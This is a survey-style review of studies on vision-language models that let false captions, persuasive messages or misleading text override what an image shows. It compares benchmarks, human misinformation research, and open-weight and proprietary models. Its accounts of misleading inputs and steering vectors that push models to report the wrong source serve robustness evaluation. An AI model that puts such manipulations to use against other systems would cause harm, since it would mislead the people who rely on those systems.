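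Every such pair contains one answer that matches the text and one that matches the image. For InternVL3-8B, the text-matching answers from these pairs make up about half of all text-matching answers in the paired test. But a model with no preference for "dog" could also answer "dog" both times if the dog is easy to see and the cat is hard to make out, by following the first image and the second document. The figures of 28% to 41% are therefore upper limits on the share of pairs that a preference for one concept explains.

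Basavaraj and Chandel measured the models' attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token's vector draws on the others, to see whether models use the image less when a document contradicts it. In three of the four models, the share of attention on the image rose slightly when the document was false, mostly in the last third of the layers. Among the questions with false documents, a lower share was associated with answers that followed the text, but this is only a correlation, since a model could attend less to an image because the image is hard to read.

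### Keeping track of the source

A caption could also prevail because the model mixes up its sources and treats a statement from the text as something in the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well 11 open-weight models keep the two apart. Each model received a photograph with a caption from an unrelated photograph, and had to report what was in the image or what was in the caption. The researchers scored the answers by selectivity:

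selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source

A score of 1 means the model always used the requested source, and 0 means it used both equally often. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while many smaller models often reported the wrong source.

This ability depends partly on labels. Some models place special tokens around the image, and the prompts put "Caption:" before the caption. When the researchers removed both, three of the best models still reported the image well, but their selectivity for the caption fell to around zero or below. Swapping the labels lowered selectivity without reversing it. Image tokens differ so much from text tokens that a simple classifier can separate them perfectly, so the models can recognise an image without a label, but an unlabelled caption looks like any other text in the prompt.

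The effect also depended on the word used in the question. Without labels, Qwen2.5-VL-32B still did well when asked what was in the "text", but not when asked about the "caption" or the "document". If a system pastes retrieved passages into a prompt without marking them, an instruction to be careful with "the document" may not work, because nothing identifies which words are the document.

Two further experiments show that the models use this information. In the first, the researchers removed the labels but kept the vectors that the image and caption tokens had developed with the labels present. Selectivity for the caption recovered from about zero to around 0.6 in two of the three models, so the labels had already changed the vectors of the words that followed them. In the second, the researchers trained small vectors to make the model report the wrong source, and added them to the labels'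 vectors. In the early and middle layers, this drove the selectivity of Qwen2.5-VL-32B close to −1, but the effect weakened in later layers.

Given these results, confusion about the source is unlikely to be the main cause of errors in the larger models, at least when the question specifies the source. But most questions, such as "What colour is the middle sail?", don't specify whether to use the photograph or the caption. A model could therefore track exactly where "blue" came from and still give it as the answer. Confusion may well contribute to errors in smaller models.

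The earlier study by Hua and colleagues looked for the same information inside four models with 7 billion parameters each. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. After the early layers, these classifiers could identify both the object in the image and the object in the caption with high accuracy. Another classifier detected whether the two matched, and its accuracy approached 100% in the last layers. So the models still contained information about the image and about its conflict with the caption, but the classifiers' success doesn't show that the models use that information.

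Hua and colleagues then sorted the vectors into groups of similar ones. If the groups matched the objects in the images, the image was the more prominent source in the model, and if they matched the objects in the captions, the caption was. The difference between how well the groups matched the images and the captions predicted how accurately the models reported the requested source, with a correlation of 0.94. But the vectors came from the last layer, just before the model produces its answer, where vectors that lead to the same answer will resemble one another. The correlation may therefore show only that the last layer contains the answer, not that the prominence of a source affects it.

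Their experiments on attention heads provide more evidence about causes. An attention head is one of many units in each layer that move information between tokens. The researchers multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL and observed how the answers changed. Some heads made the model report the image more often, whichever source the question asked for, and others did the same for the caption. A third type, which they call router heads, made the model favour the source the question named. Amplifying one router head improved the reporting of both sources on most of the datasets. Individual heads can therefore steer the model towards either source, though the study tested them only on questions that name the source, not on ordinary ones.

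### What training contributes

None of this explains why a sentence carries so much weight in the first place. Deng and colleagues suggest that it "may stem from" the training data. Developers usually build a VLM on a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of text, and they add images later, so the model has seen far more text than images. The *Supplementary Material of Words or Vision* supports the idea with a theorem. For a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, it gives an upper limit on the expected error on questions with images. One part of that limit is:

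N ÷ (M + N) × the largest possible gap between the model's errors on the two kinds of data

The first factor is 0.9 with 900 text-only examples and 100 with images, and 0.5 with equal numbers of each. More text-only data therefore raises this part of the limit, unless the gap is zero.

The theorem doesn't show that text-heavy training causes text-following, because a higher upper limit on errors doesn't mean that more errors occur. It also covers errors of every kind on questions with images, and has no term for a conflict between an image and a caption. It assumes that the model learns from both kinds of data together, whereas many VLMs learn from text first. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision are also built on language models, yet both favoured the image in the 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. Heavy training on text therefore can't be enough by itself to make a model favour text.

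Instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to respond to requests, is another plausible cause, though this is also a conjecture. If the text in the training examples is nearly always correct and useful, training does little to teach the model to discount it. Testing either idea would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of data, for instance with more or fewer false captions, and comparing their flip rates.

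There is better evidence that later training can change how far a model follows text. Li and colleagues compared decision models with the general-purpose models they were built on. False descriptions of the image made 51.6% of Qwen3.5-4B's right answers wrong, but only 23.7% of those of d3-mini, a decision model built on it. Accurate descriptions raised the general-purpose models' accuracy by 10.3 points on average but lowered the decision models' accuracy by 3.4. The further training seems to have reduced the influence of added text in general, without teaching the models to tell true text from false. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training did this, and the general-purpose models had to answer in a format that the decision models were specially built for.

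### Rejecting a claim and still following it

A model can follow a false claim even when it can detect that the claim is false. Li and colleagues tested this with 456 tasks, such as judging whether a robot had succeeded or a product had a defect. Each task came with a false description of something in the image. They also asked the models separately, as a yes-or-no question, whether each description was true of the image.

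The eight decision models rejected 86.5% of the false claims in this check. When the same claims accompanied the tasks, the models got 26.4% of the tasks wrong. The error rate was 55.0% when the model had accepted the claim in the separate check and 21.5% when it had rejected it. Because the models rejected far more claims than they accepted, about seven in ten errors involved a claim the model had rejected.

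The false claims may not have caused all of these errors, since the models also make mistakes without added text. But across the benchmark, false descriptions turned 18.8% of the decision models' right answers into wrong ones. When Li and colleagues told the models to consult the image first, their error rate after rejecting a claim fell from 21.5% to 14.7%. In the cases that the instruction corrected, the models could reject the claim and do the task, but didn't do both together without being told to consult the image.

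The separate check is easier than the task in that it asks the model only about the claim, whereas in the task the model has to examine the claim unprompted. A high rejection rate could also come partly from a tendency to answer "no", in which case the model would often reject true claims too.

The same weighing of image against text may explain why a model rejects a claim when asked about it but fails to act on that rejection. In the example of the sail, the image gives a log-odds of 2 for red. If someone asks only "Is the sail blue?", no text competes with the image and the model should answer "no". If the caption is added as a statement, with its log-odds of 3 for blue, the same model answers "blue", even though the image contributes the same log-odds as before. The formula by Barua and colleagues would therefore predict such a gap whenever the image evidence favours the right answer but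 is weaker than the text evidence, though nobody has fitted the formula to these decision models.

The differences between tasks fit this explanation. Among questions the decision models had first answered correctly, false descriptions led them to the suggested wrong answer on 43% of those about industrial defects, but only 8% of those about document type. A scratch on a metal part is often small and faint, while the layout of an invoice or a letter is easy to see. If weak image evidence is the reason, enlarging the defect in the image should make the models follow the same false description less often.

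## Whether people catch these errors more readily

People probably resist some misleading captions better than vision-language models do, but no published study appears to have tested people and models on the same images, questions and captions. The claim that such errors are obvious to people rests on intuition, on tests in which the misleading material was in the image, and on the judgments of annotators who knew they were checking for errors. Psychologists have found that people often overlook false details in a text, especially details that the question doesn't ask about.

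### Intuitions and measurements

In *RoCOCO*, Park, Um and colleagues (2023) changed one word in each caption of a standard set of photographs. For example, a woman with a red umbrella became a woman with a red gun. They added the altered captions to the pool from which models had to pick the right caption for a photograph. One model, BLIP, ranked a correct caption first for 81.9% of the photographs without the altered captions and for 48.4% with them. Park and colleagues call the alterations "too obvious for humans", though they offer this as an intuition. It is surely right about the gun, but readers might easily miss other changes, such as a metal rack becoming a wood one or a Thanksgiving dinner becoming a Christmas dinner.

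Three studies come closer to measuring what people notice. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about images that are misleading in themselves, such as stools that look like mushrooms, and a later version of the paper adds a test with people. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had volunteers search image descriptions for a wrong word. *MAD-Sherlock* (2024) presents an AI system for detecting misinformation and includes a test of how people judge photographs and their captions.

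| Study | Participants | Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MVI-Bench* | 4 students | Answer 1,248 multiple-choice questions, half of them about misleading images | At most 5 seconds per question | 98.2% right on the misleading images |
| Pang and colleagues | 40 volunteers, 5 for each description | Find the wrong word in a description, if there is one | At most 15 seconds per description | 351 errors easy to find, 219 hard to find |
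| *MAD-Sherlock* | 30 volunteers | Judge whether 10 photographs with captions are misinformation, then reconsider after reading the system's view | Under 13 minutes on average for all ten | 6 people gave up a right answer after a wrong argument |

The first result is the strongest evidence of a human advantage. GPT-5 Chat, the best of the 18 models when they answered without a reasoning step, got 63.8% of the questions about misleading images right, 34 points below the students. The choice of questions favoured people, because Chen and colleagues removed 330 of the original 1,578 items that two small models had found easy and discarded questions the human reviewers could not agree on. Even if GPT-5 Chat had answered all 330 correctly, it would have scored only about 71%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

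However, the students saw no misleading text. They could tell stools from mushrooms within five seconds, but we don't know how many would have changed their answer if a caption had called the stools mushrooms.

The volunteers in the second study did have to compare text with an image. Each faulty description contained exactly one wrong word. Pang and colleagues called an error obvious if at least four of the five people found it. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. They left out the errors in between. These cut-offs imply that people found, on average, between 49% and 85% of the errors in the final dataset, so they missed at least 15% even though they were looking for errors and could see the image.

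In one example, everyone noticed that the word "cloudless" was wrong, but only one person in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood. The median response to the description of the boat took 2.3 seconds, so most people probably accepted it without looking closely.

We can infer little about ordinary captions from the number of elusive errors, because the model that wrote the descriptions was instructed to speculate about unclear details. The kinds of error are more informative. People easily caught mentions of objects that weren't there and other mistakes about the whole scene, but often missed wrong materials, small attributes and relations between nearby things. They might also miss the errors in Oamen and colleagues' false captions for scientific figures, which concern secondary details such as minor trends.

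In one of the third study's ten cases, the AI system wrongly argued that a photograph and caption were not misinformation, and six people changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is the direct counterpart of a flip. At most 30 people were right at first, so at least 20% of them flipped. A single case can't show whether people or models are easier to mislead, but some of these volunteers accepted a false argument even though they knew they were judging possible misinformation.

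Annotators' checks are weaker evidence, because annotators know what to look for. In *Mismatch Quest* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2023), three people per item judged whether a ready-made explanation of a mismatch between image and text was correct. All three agreed on 66% of the items, and only those entered the test set. The explanation had already pointed out the supposed error, so the 66% doesn't measure how often people detect errors themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated how serious the errors in image descriptions were, but every description they rated contained an error. The auditors of MoGround's questions also knew which faults they were checking for.

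### Reasons to expect a human advantage

People can look at a picture again when a caption makes them doubt what they saw, although most of the volunteers who read about the wooden boat probably did not. A model also has the image in its input, but many models encode it only once and cannot enlarge a detail unless the surrounding software allows it.

People also tend to know which source a question is about. If someone points to a photograph and asks, "What colour is the middle sail?", the listener will normally assume the question is about the photograph, whatever the caption says. A model may need an explicit instruction to do the same.

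A third reason is that people can often remember where a claim came from. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a theory of it in their review *Source Monitoring*. On their account, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much visual detail it contains and what they were thinking at the time. Memories of things seen usually contain more visual detail than memories of things read, so the inference is often right. It can go wrong when people judge hastily or have vividly imagined what they read. For example, someone who reads about a blue sail and pictures it may later remember having seen it. Hua and colleagues tested the corresponding ability in models, with mixed results.

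Finally, a person who finds one error in a caption may trust the rest of it less. Most tests of models put each question in a fresh prompt, so a model can't learn from an earlier false caption. The three studies above didn't measure how much such distrust helps people.

Paying attention to a source can also bias people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people judged news comments, some of which contained logical fallacies. Everyone saw the same comments, but labels attributed them to a human, an AI or both, depending on the group. There was also a control group. According to the paper's full title, the labels biased people's judgements more than those of language models. The study used no images, but a caption from a respected source could plausibly have a similar effect.

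Research on the senses gives another reason to expect people to catch these errors more readily. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) cites findings by Ernst and Banks and by Ernst and Bülthoff that people combine information from different senses and rely less on the noisier one. The paper tests whether six open-weight VLMs do something similar with images and text. On arithmetic problems, five of the six shifted more strongly away from degraded text than from degraded images. On 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six shifted more strongly away from degraded images.

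In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), six VLMs and two robot-control policies mostly gave more weight to the more reliable source, but they adjusted to reliability only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text.

People come close to the ideal observer when they combine sight and touch, but that result can't show how well they weigh a photograph against a caption. A caption is a statement by someone who may be wrong, and clear print doesn't make it more likely to be true.

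### False details that people miss

When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, known as the Moses illusion, in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, they told participants that some of the questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Even so, in 52.3% of the responses to four such questions, people who knew the relevant facts answered as if the question were correct.

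In a second experiment, participants judged true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The share of responses that missed the error fell to 26.5%. This suggests that people check a detail more carefully when a sentence puts it in focus. But judging a statement instead of answering a question may also have made people more critical, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the focus.

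*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* gives a common explanation, that people settle for a "good enough" understanding of a sentence and don't check every part of it. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, so the sentence seems to make sense and people answer automatically.

The question asks for a number, so the wrong name is a detail the question doesn't ask about. The illusion therefore suggests that people would often overlook the error in "Four boats head for the harbour" if the photograph showed three boats and they were asked about the colour of a sail.

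People may well catch the error far more often if the caption says that the middle sail is blue, because the false detail is then what they have to look for in the photograph. The Moses experiments can't confirm this, because participants had no picture to consult and the error was in the question, not in a separate text.

Misinformation experiments, by contrast, begin with something participants have seen. In one experiment in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car accident and then asked them questions about it. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car had been going when it passed the barn on a country road, although the film contained no barn. The other half got the question without the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second. The question presupposed a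 barn without claiming there was one, much as a caption can imply a false answer without stating it.

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) found a larger effect with slides of a car at a road sign. Participants then got a question that mentioned either the sign they had seen or a different one. When they later chose between slides of the two signs, 75% of those whose question mentioned the correct sign picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the other sign.

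McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) questioned whether the false text had changed anyone's memory. Some participants might never have noticed the original detail, and others might have remembered it but trusted the experimenter's wording more. They therefore gave a test that offered the original detail and a new one, but not the false one. Misled participants did about as well as participants who had not been misled. In these experiments, the false text seems to have changed people's answers without erasing what they remembered.

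The form of the test can also reduce the effect. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) found that misled people often said they had seen things they had only read about, but did not make this error when they had to give the source of each item. People may therefore have information about a source but not use it until a question requires it. Similarly, some models can report what the image shows when the question names the image as the source.

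These experiments differ greatly from tests of VLMs because the students in Loftus's experiment could not check the film again, whereas a model has the image in its input while it answers. The students were more like someone who studies a chart, turns the page and later recalls it with the help of a wrong caption. The experiments don't measure how often the caption would mislead that person with the chart still in view.

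Even people's own words can interfere with their memory of an image. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that people find a face harder to recognise after describing it, and that the size of the effect depends on when they describe it. Li and Zhang found something similar in models, which answered questions about small details less accurately after describing a photograph, though the models, unlike the people, still had access to the image.

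### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give people and models the same images, questions, answer options and captions. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) made a similar comparison using text. Its 120 participants and several language models followed identical instructions to rate, from 0 to 7, how likely the presupposition of each of the same 90 conditional sentences was to be true. In a test with captions, the instructions should not mention errors, and the image should stay in view until the person has answered. Time limits have no exact equivalent for models, so testing some people with a limit and others without one would help.

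People remember their answers, so researchers couldn't simply ask the same person each question twice, as they do with models. They would have to show each person every question once, randomly with or without the caption, and compare accuracy between the two versions. This would measure the drop in accuracy but not the flip rate. The two are almost the same when people answer nearly every question correctly from the image alone, so easy questions would suit the test best.

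Noticing one false caption warns a person that others may be false too. Each person should therefore see only a few false captions among many true ones, and researchers should report the results for the first false caption separately. To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%, they would need about 200 answers in each group by the usual statistical standards. With two false captions per person, each group would need somewhat more than 100 people, because two answers from the same person aren't independent.

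A comparison of people and models should include some captions that contain nothing false. Zhou and colleagues' hand-written captions mention wrong answer options without answering the question. Spotting errors would not protect people from a true caption of this kind, so a comparison that used only false captions could exaggerate their advantage.

The test should also score answers and error reports separately. If the sail in the photograph is red and the caption calls it blue, there are four main outcomes:

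| Answer | Reports that the caption is wrong | Does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | Noticed the error and resisted it | Followed the image, perhaps without noticing the error |
| "Blue" | Noticed the error but followed the caption anyway | Followed the caption |

The models that Li and colleagues tested often followed caption claims that they had rejected in a separate check. A comparison with people therefore needs both error reports and answers. Error reports alone would make these models look more robust than they are, and a person who never read the caption would get full credit if only answers were scored.

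Researchers would have to ask people about errors after all the other questions, showing each image and caption again, because asking earlier would warn them about the errors. For models, these questions can go in a separate prompt. Researchers could also count how often people and models mention an error without being asked, which would come closest to testing whether people notice such errors more readily than models do.

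## How open-weight and proprietary models compare

The largest proprietary models, which people can use only through the developer's service, usually resist misleading text better than open-weight models do. Their smaller, cheaper versions often do no better than open-weight models, and in some tests an open-weight model beats every proprietary one. Knowing whether a model's parameters are public therefore doesn't help much in predicting how it will handle a false caption.

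The table below compares six studies that tested both open-weight and proprietary models. Five of them used still images. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) used short videos with sound, with separate questions about the visuals and the audio. The means are simple averages over the models in each group.

| Study | Date | Measure | Proprietary models | Open-weight models | Main weakness of the comparison |
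|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 2025 | Text preference ratio with false text, photographs | 10% to 83%, mean 43% | 29% to 86%, mean 65% | Half of the open-weight models come from one family |
| Chen and colleagues | November 2025 | Accuracy lost to a false caption, visual questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.9%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 16.9% | Qwen3-Omni 0.6%, ChatBridge 29.9% | Few models, very simple captions |
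| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Right answers kept after one persuasive message | 16% to 85%, mean 50% | 30% to 65%, mean 53% | No open-weight model above 8 billion parameters |
| Oamen and colleagues | 2026 | Caption-resistance score | 0.89 for both models | 0.05 to 0.74, mean 0.41 | Only two proprietary models, both strong |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | Flip rate with tempting captions | 9.1% and 11.7% | 11.3% to 55.6%, mean 27.4% | Only 63 questions about images |
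| Lai and Huang | 2026 | Accuracy with false text, unusual images | 8% to 67%, mean 42% | 42% to 78%, mean 56% | Scores depend heavily on the wording |

### Tests that favour proprietary models

Deng and colleagues concluded that open-weight models rely more on text, but that the smaller proprietary models share this weakness. The next table splits the proprietary models by size and shows how much of its image-only accuracy each group kept when false text was present.

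| Task | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 96% | 62% | 51% |
| Documents | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Mathematics with figures | 79% | 47% | 58% |
| Brands of websites | 101% | 94% | 73% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did much better than the other models on all four tasks. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku were closer to the open-weight models than to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on the first two tasks, and did worse than the open-weight models on mathematics. Three of the six open-weight models are versions of LLaVA-NeXT, which did very badly on documents. The other three kept 60% of their accuracy on that task, slightly more than the two small proprietary models.

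The text preference ratio alone can hide this gap. On photographs, GPT-4o's ratio (27%) was almost the same as Qwen2-VL-7B's, but GPT-4o kept 90% of its accuracy while Qwen2-VL-7B kept only 59%.

The gap looks clearest in SciFigBench, where models described scientific figures that had partly false captions. The last column below gives the quality of each model's descriptions, out of 100, when it saw the same 100 figures without captions.

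| Model | Group | Caption-resistance score | Description score without a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 0.89 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 0.89 | 89.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.74 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open-weight | 0.54 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open-weight | 0.43 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Open-weight | 0.38 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Open-weight | 0.30 | 77.3 |
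| Phi-4 Multimodal | Open-weight | 0.05 | 59.5 |

Both proprietary models beat every open-weight model, and the 95% confidence interval for their scores (0.85 to 0.93) lies well above Llama 4 Maverick's 0.74. But they were also the best at describing figures without captions, so the test can't separate resistance to captions from skill at reading figures. Oamen and colleagues tested no small proprietary models, such as a Flash or mini version, which might have scored much lower.

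Caption-resistance scores differ more among the open-weight models than between the open-weight and proprietary groups. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-235B described figures about equally well, but their scores differ by 0.20. Gemma-3-27B and Phi-4 Multimodal were also close in description quality, but their scores differ by 0.33.

The advantage of proprietary models also depends on the kind of misleading text. On SciFigBench questions that misquote a number from the figure, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.75. On questions that the figure can't answer, Llama 4 Maverick and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B both scored 0.94, between GPT-5.2 (0.92) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.95). On questions about things that aren't in the figure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, and the two open-weight models scored 0.63 and 0.67.

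Zhou and colleagues tested two proprietary models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on MoGround's hand-written captions. Earlier Gemini and Claude models had written and checked the questions in the main set, so the hand-written set was the more independent test. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 9.1% of its right answers and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 11.7%, compared with an average of 27.4% for the seven open-weight models.

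The two proprietary models changed far fewer of their answers than the open-weight average, but there is no clear gap between them and the best open-weight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 5 of 55 answers (9.1%) and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 7 of 60 (11.7%), while InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each changed 6 of 53 (11.3%). The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.5 Flash runs from about 4% to 20%, so this test can't rank the four models.

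Both proprietary models fit the general pattern that models which read images well flip less often. But for their image-only accuracies of 87% and 95%, the line fitted to flip rate and grounding strength gives flip rates of about 4% and 2%, well below the measured rates. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that both models land where the relation predicts.

### Tests that do not

Zhang and colleagues found that open-weight and proprietary models had almost the same average results, because the two best and the two worst models were all proprietary. After one persuasive message, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85% of its right answers and GPT-4o kept 70%, more than any open-weight model. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 27% and GPT-4o mini kept 16%, less than any open-weight model.

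Which group did better also depended on the type of message. When the message only insisted that the false answer was correct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 75% to 82% of their answers, while the best proprietary model kept 62%. When the message cited supposed details of the image to support the false answer, the best proprietary model kept 91%, and no open-weight model kept more than 50%. A caption that simply states a falsehood is more like the first type of message.

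In Lai and Huang's experiment with images that defy common sense, an open-weight model scored highest when given false text. The columns below show accuracy without text, with the original false text, with the same text plus an instruction to compare it with the image step by step, and with new false text that GPT-4o wrote for 100 of the images.

| Model | Group | No text | False text | False text, step by step | GPT-4o's false text |
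|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | Open-weight | 56.2% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 56.3% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 8.6% | 52.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 36.1% | 49.3% | 39.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Open-weight | 35.7% | 41.7% | 55.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 26.3% | 7.9% | 48.1% | 68.0% |

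With the original text, the open-weight models averaged 56% and the proprietary ones 42%. This lead came entirely from GPT-5.1's very low score, since the other two proprietary models averaged almost 60%. The lead also disappeared when the models had to compare the sources step by step, as the open-weight average fell to 50% and the proprietary average rose to 53%. With GPT-4o's text, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Qwen3-VL Instruct.

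These reversals show that proprietary models are not always more robust than open-weight ones. It doesn't follow that open-weight models are generally more robust, because the scores in this experiment depend on more than resistance to falsehoods.

Chen and colleagues used 658 videos in which one visible object makes the sound. They put a false one-word caption such as "Vehicle" before the question and asked the models to choose the class that best described what the video showed. The caption lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, by 0.6 percentage points and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.9. This suggests that one open-weight model did about as well as a leading proprietary one. The difference between them is only eight or nine videos, too few to show that Qwen3-Omni is more robust.

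Other models did much worse. The false caption lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 16.9% and that of ChatBridge, an open-weight model, by 29.9%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an older, smaller model related to Qwen3-Omni, fell from 76.7% to 37.8%.

The question asked explicitly about the visual content, so the task was easy for a model that can tell its sources apart. When the question was about the sound instead, the caption made every model perform much worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni. Even without the caption, the models were much worse at recognising sounds than visual content, which fits the finding that text does more harm where the other evidence is weak.

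Chen and colleagues got a different result when they added 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost at most 10.4%, while Qwen3-Omni lost far more and ChatBridge failed almost completely. They conclude that proprietary models are better at filtering out distant, irrelevant text, and suggest that this is because of how these models direct their attention. But the conclusion rests on two models from one developer, and nobody outside Google can inspect a Gemini model's attention to check the explanation. In the main experiment, a third Gemini model, 2.0 Flash-Lite, declined about as much as the open-weight Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

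Results with the long text also depend on how much a model can read. Chen and colleagues left out one open-weight model, PandaGPT, because it can handle only about 400 tokens, and a similar limit might explain ChatBridge's failure. Qwen3-Omni's results are more informative because they show that a model can be robust to one kind of text but not another. It was almost immune to a short false caption but not to a long irrelevant text.

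### Models that read images equally well

The advantage of proprietary models could come partly from reading images better. We can test this by comparing open-weight and proprietary models with similar image-only accuracy.

For each task in Deng and colleagues' results, we can pair each proprietary model with the open-weight model closest to it in image-only accuracy. In 12 of these pairs, the two models differ by less than five percentage points on that measure. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet appear in six of the 12, and with false text they were more accurate than the open-weight model in all six. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku appear in the other six, but were more accurate in only two.

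| Task | Proprietary model, without and with false text | Open-weight model, without and with false text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | GPT-4o: 78.4%, 70.8% | LLaVA-NeXT-7B: 79.5%, 28.7% |
| Documents | Claude Sonnet: 87.0%, 84.6% | Qwen2-VL-7B: 90.5%, 57.5% |
| Documents | GPT-4o mini: 69.4%, 38.2% | Molmo-7B-D: 74.0%, 38.4% |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet: 56.3%, 49.3% | Qwen2-VL-7B: 55.4%, 28.9% |
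| Mathematics | GPT-4o mini: 52.3%, 23.9% | Qwen2-VL-7B: 55.4%, 28.9% |
| Brands | Claude Haiku: 84.4%, 78.7% | Phi3.5: 84.4%, 60.7% |

On photographs, the open-weight models in this study had a higher average image-only accuracy than the large proprietary models (80% against 66%), but they still lost more accuracy when misleading text was added. Higher image-only accuracy therefore does not fully explain the proprietary models' advantage.

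Zhang and colleagues also found that the two large proprietary models did better than the open-weight ones, even though the test used only questions that every model had first answered correctly.

In the other studies, the proprietary models' advantage shrinks or reverses. On MoGround's hand-written set, the two best open-weight models answered 84% of the questions correctly from the image alone and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 87%, and all three had almost the same flip rate. In Lai and Huang's experiment, the open-weight Qwen3-VL Instruct and the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly equal scores without text. Qwen3-VL Instruct scored 11 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original false text, but 5 points lower with the false text from GPT-4o. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised 96.7% of the videos and the open-weight Qwen3-Omni 92.9%, but the false caption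 hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash far more.

Models with equal accuracy can still differ in their answer margins. A fairer comparison would match models on both accuracy and margins, if the proprietary services provided the scores needed to calculate the margins.

### Size, age and other differences

The gap between large and small models from the same developer is often bigger than the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. After one persuasive message, GPT-4o kept 54 percentage points more of its right answers than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 57 more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. With false text about photographs, Claude Sonnet kept all of its accuracy and Claude Haiku kept about half. Most of the open-weight models in these tests have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so comparing them with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet probably also means comparing small models with large ones. We can't check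 this because the developers of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet don't publish the models' sizes.

Larger models don't always resist misleading captions better. In SciFigBench, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters scored 0.43, 0.30 and 0.54 for caption resistance. Oamen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning trains some models to rely on whatever context they receive. As evidence, they write that Gemma-3-27B resists false captions better than Phi-4 Multimodal despite describing figures less well, but according to their table, Gemma-3-27B describes figures better.

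Several studies compare recent proprietary models with older open-weight ones, and newer models tend to read images better. The open-weight models in SciFigBench were released in 2025, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was released in 2026. MoGround's open-weight models include two older LLaVA models, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels. Excluding both models lowers the open-weight average on the hand-written set from 27.4% to 19.2%.

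Studies differ in whether they let models write out their reasoning before answering. Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off for every model, which makes the comparison more even but may not reflect how people use the models. In Lai and Huang's experiment, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL scored 77.8% with the original false text, and the Thinking version scored 41.7%. This 36-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap between the group averages. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the Thinking version's reasoning, so its low score doesn't prove that reasoning makes a model easier to mislead.

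There is no clear sign that models resist false text better when they or a related model wrote it. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the persuasive messages it had written better than any other model did, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, was one of the two models they misled most. In the study by Deng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet resisted GPT-4o's false descriptions better than GPT-4o did. Switching to GPT-4o's false text raised GPT-5.1's score, but it also raised the score of Kimi K2.5, which comes from another developer. A good comparison would use text from several writers, including people.

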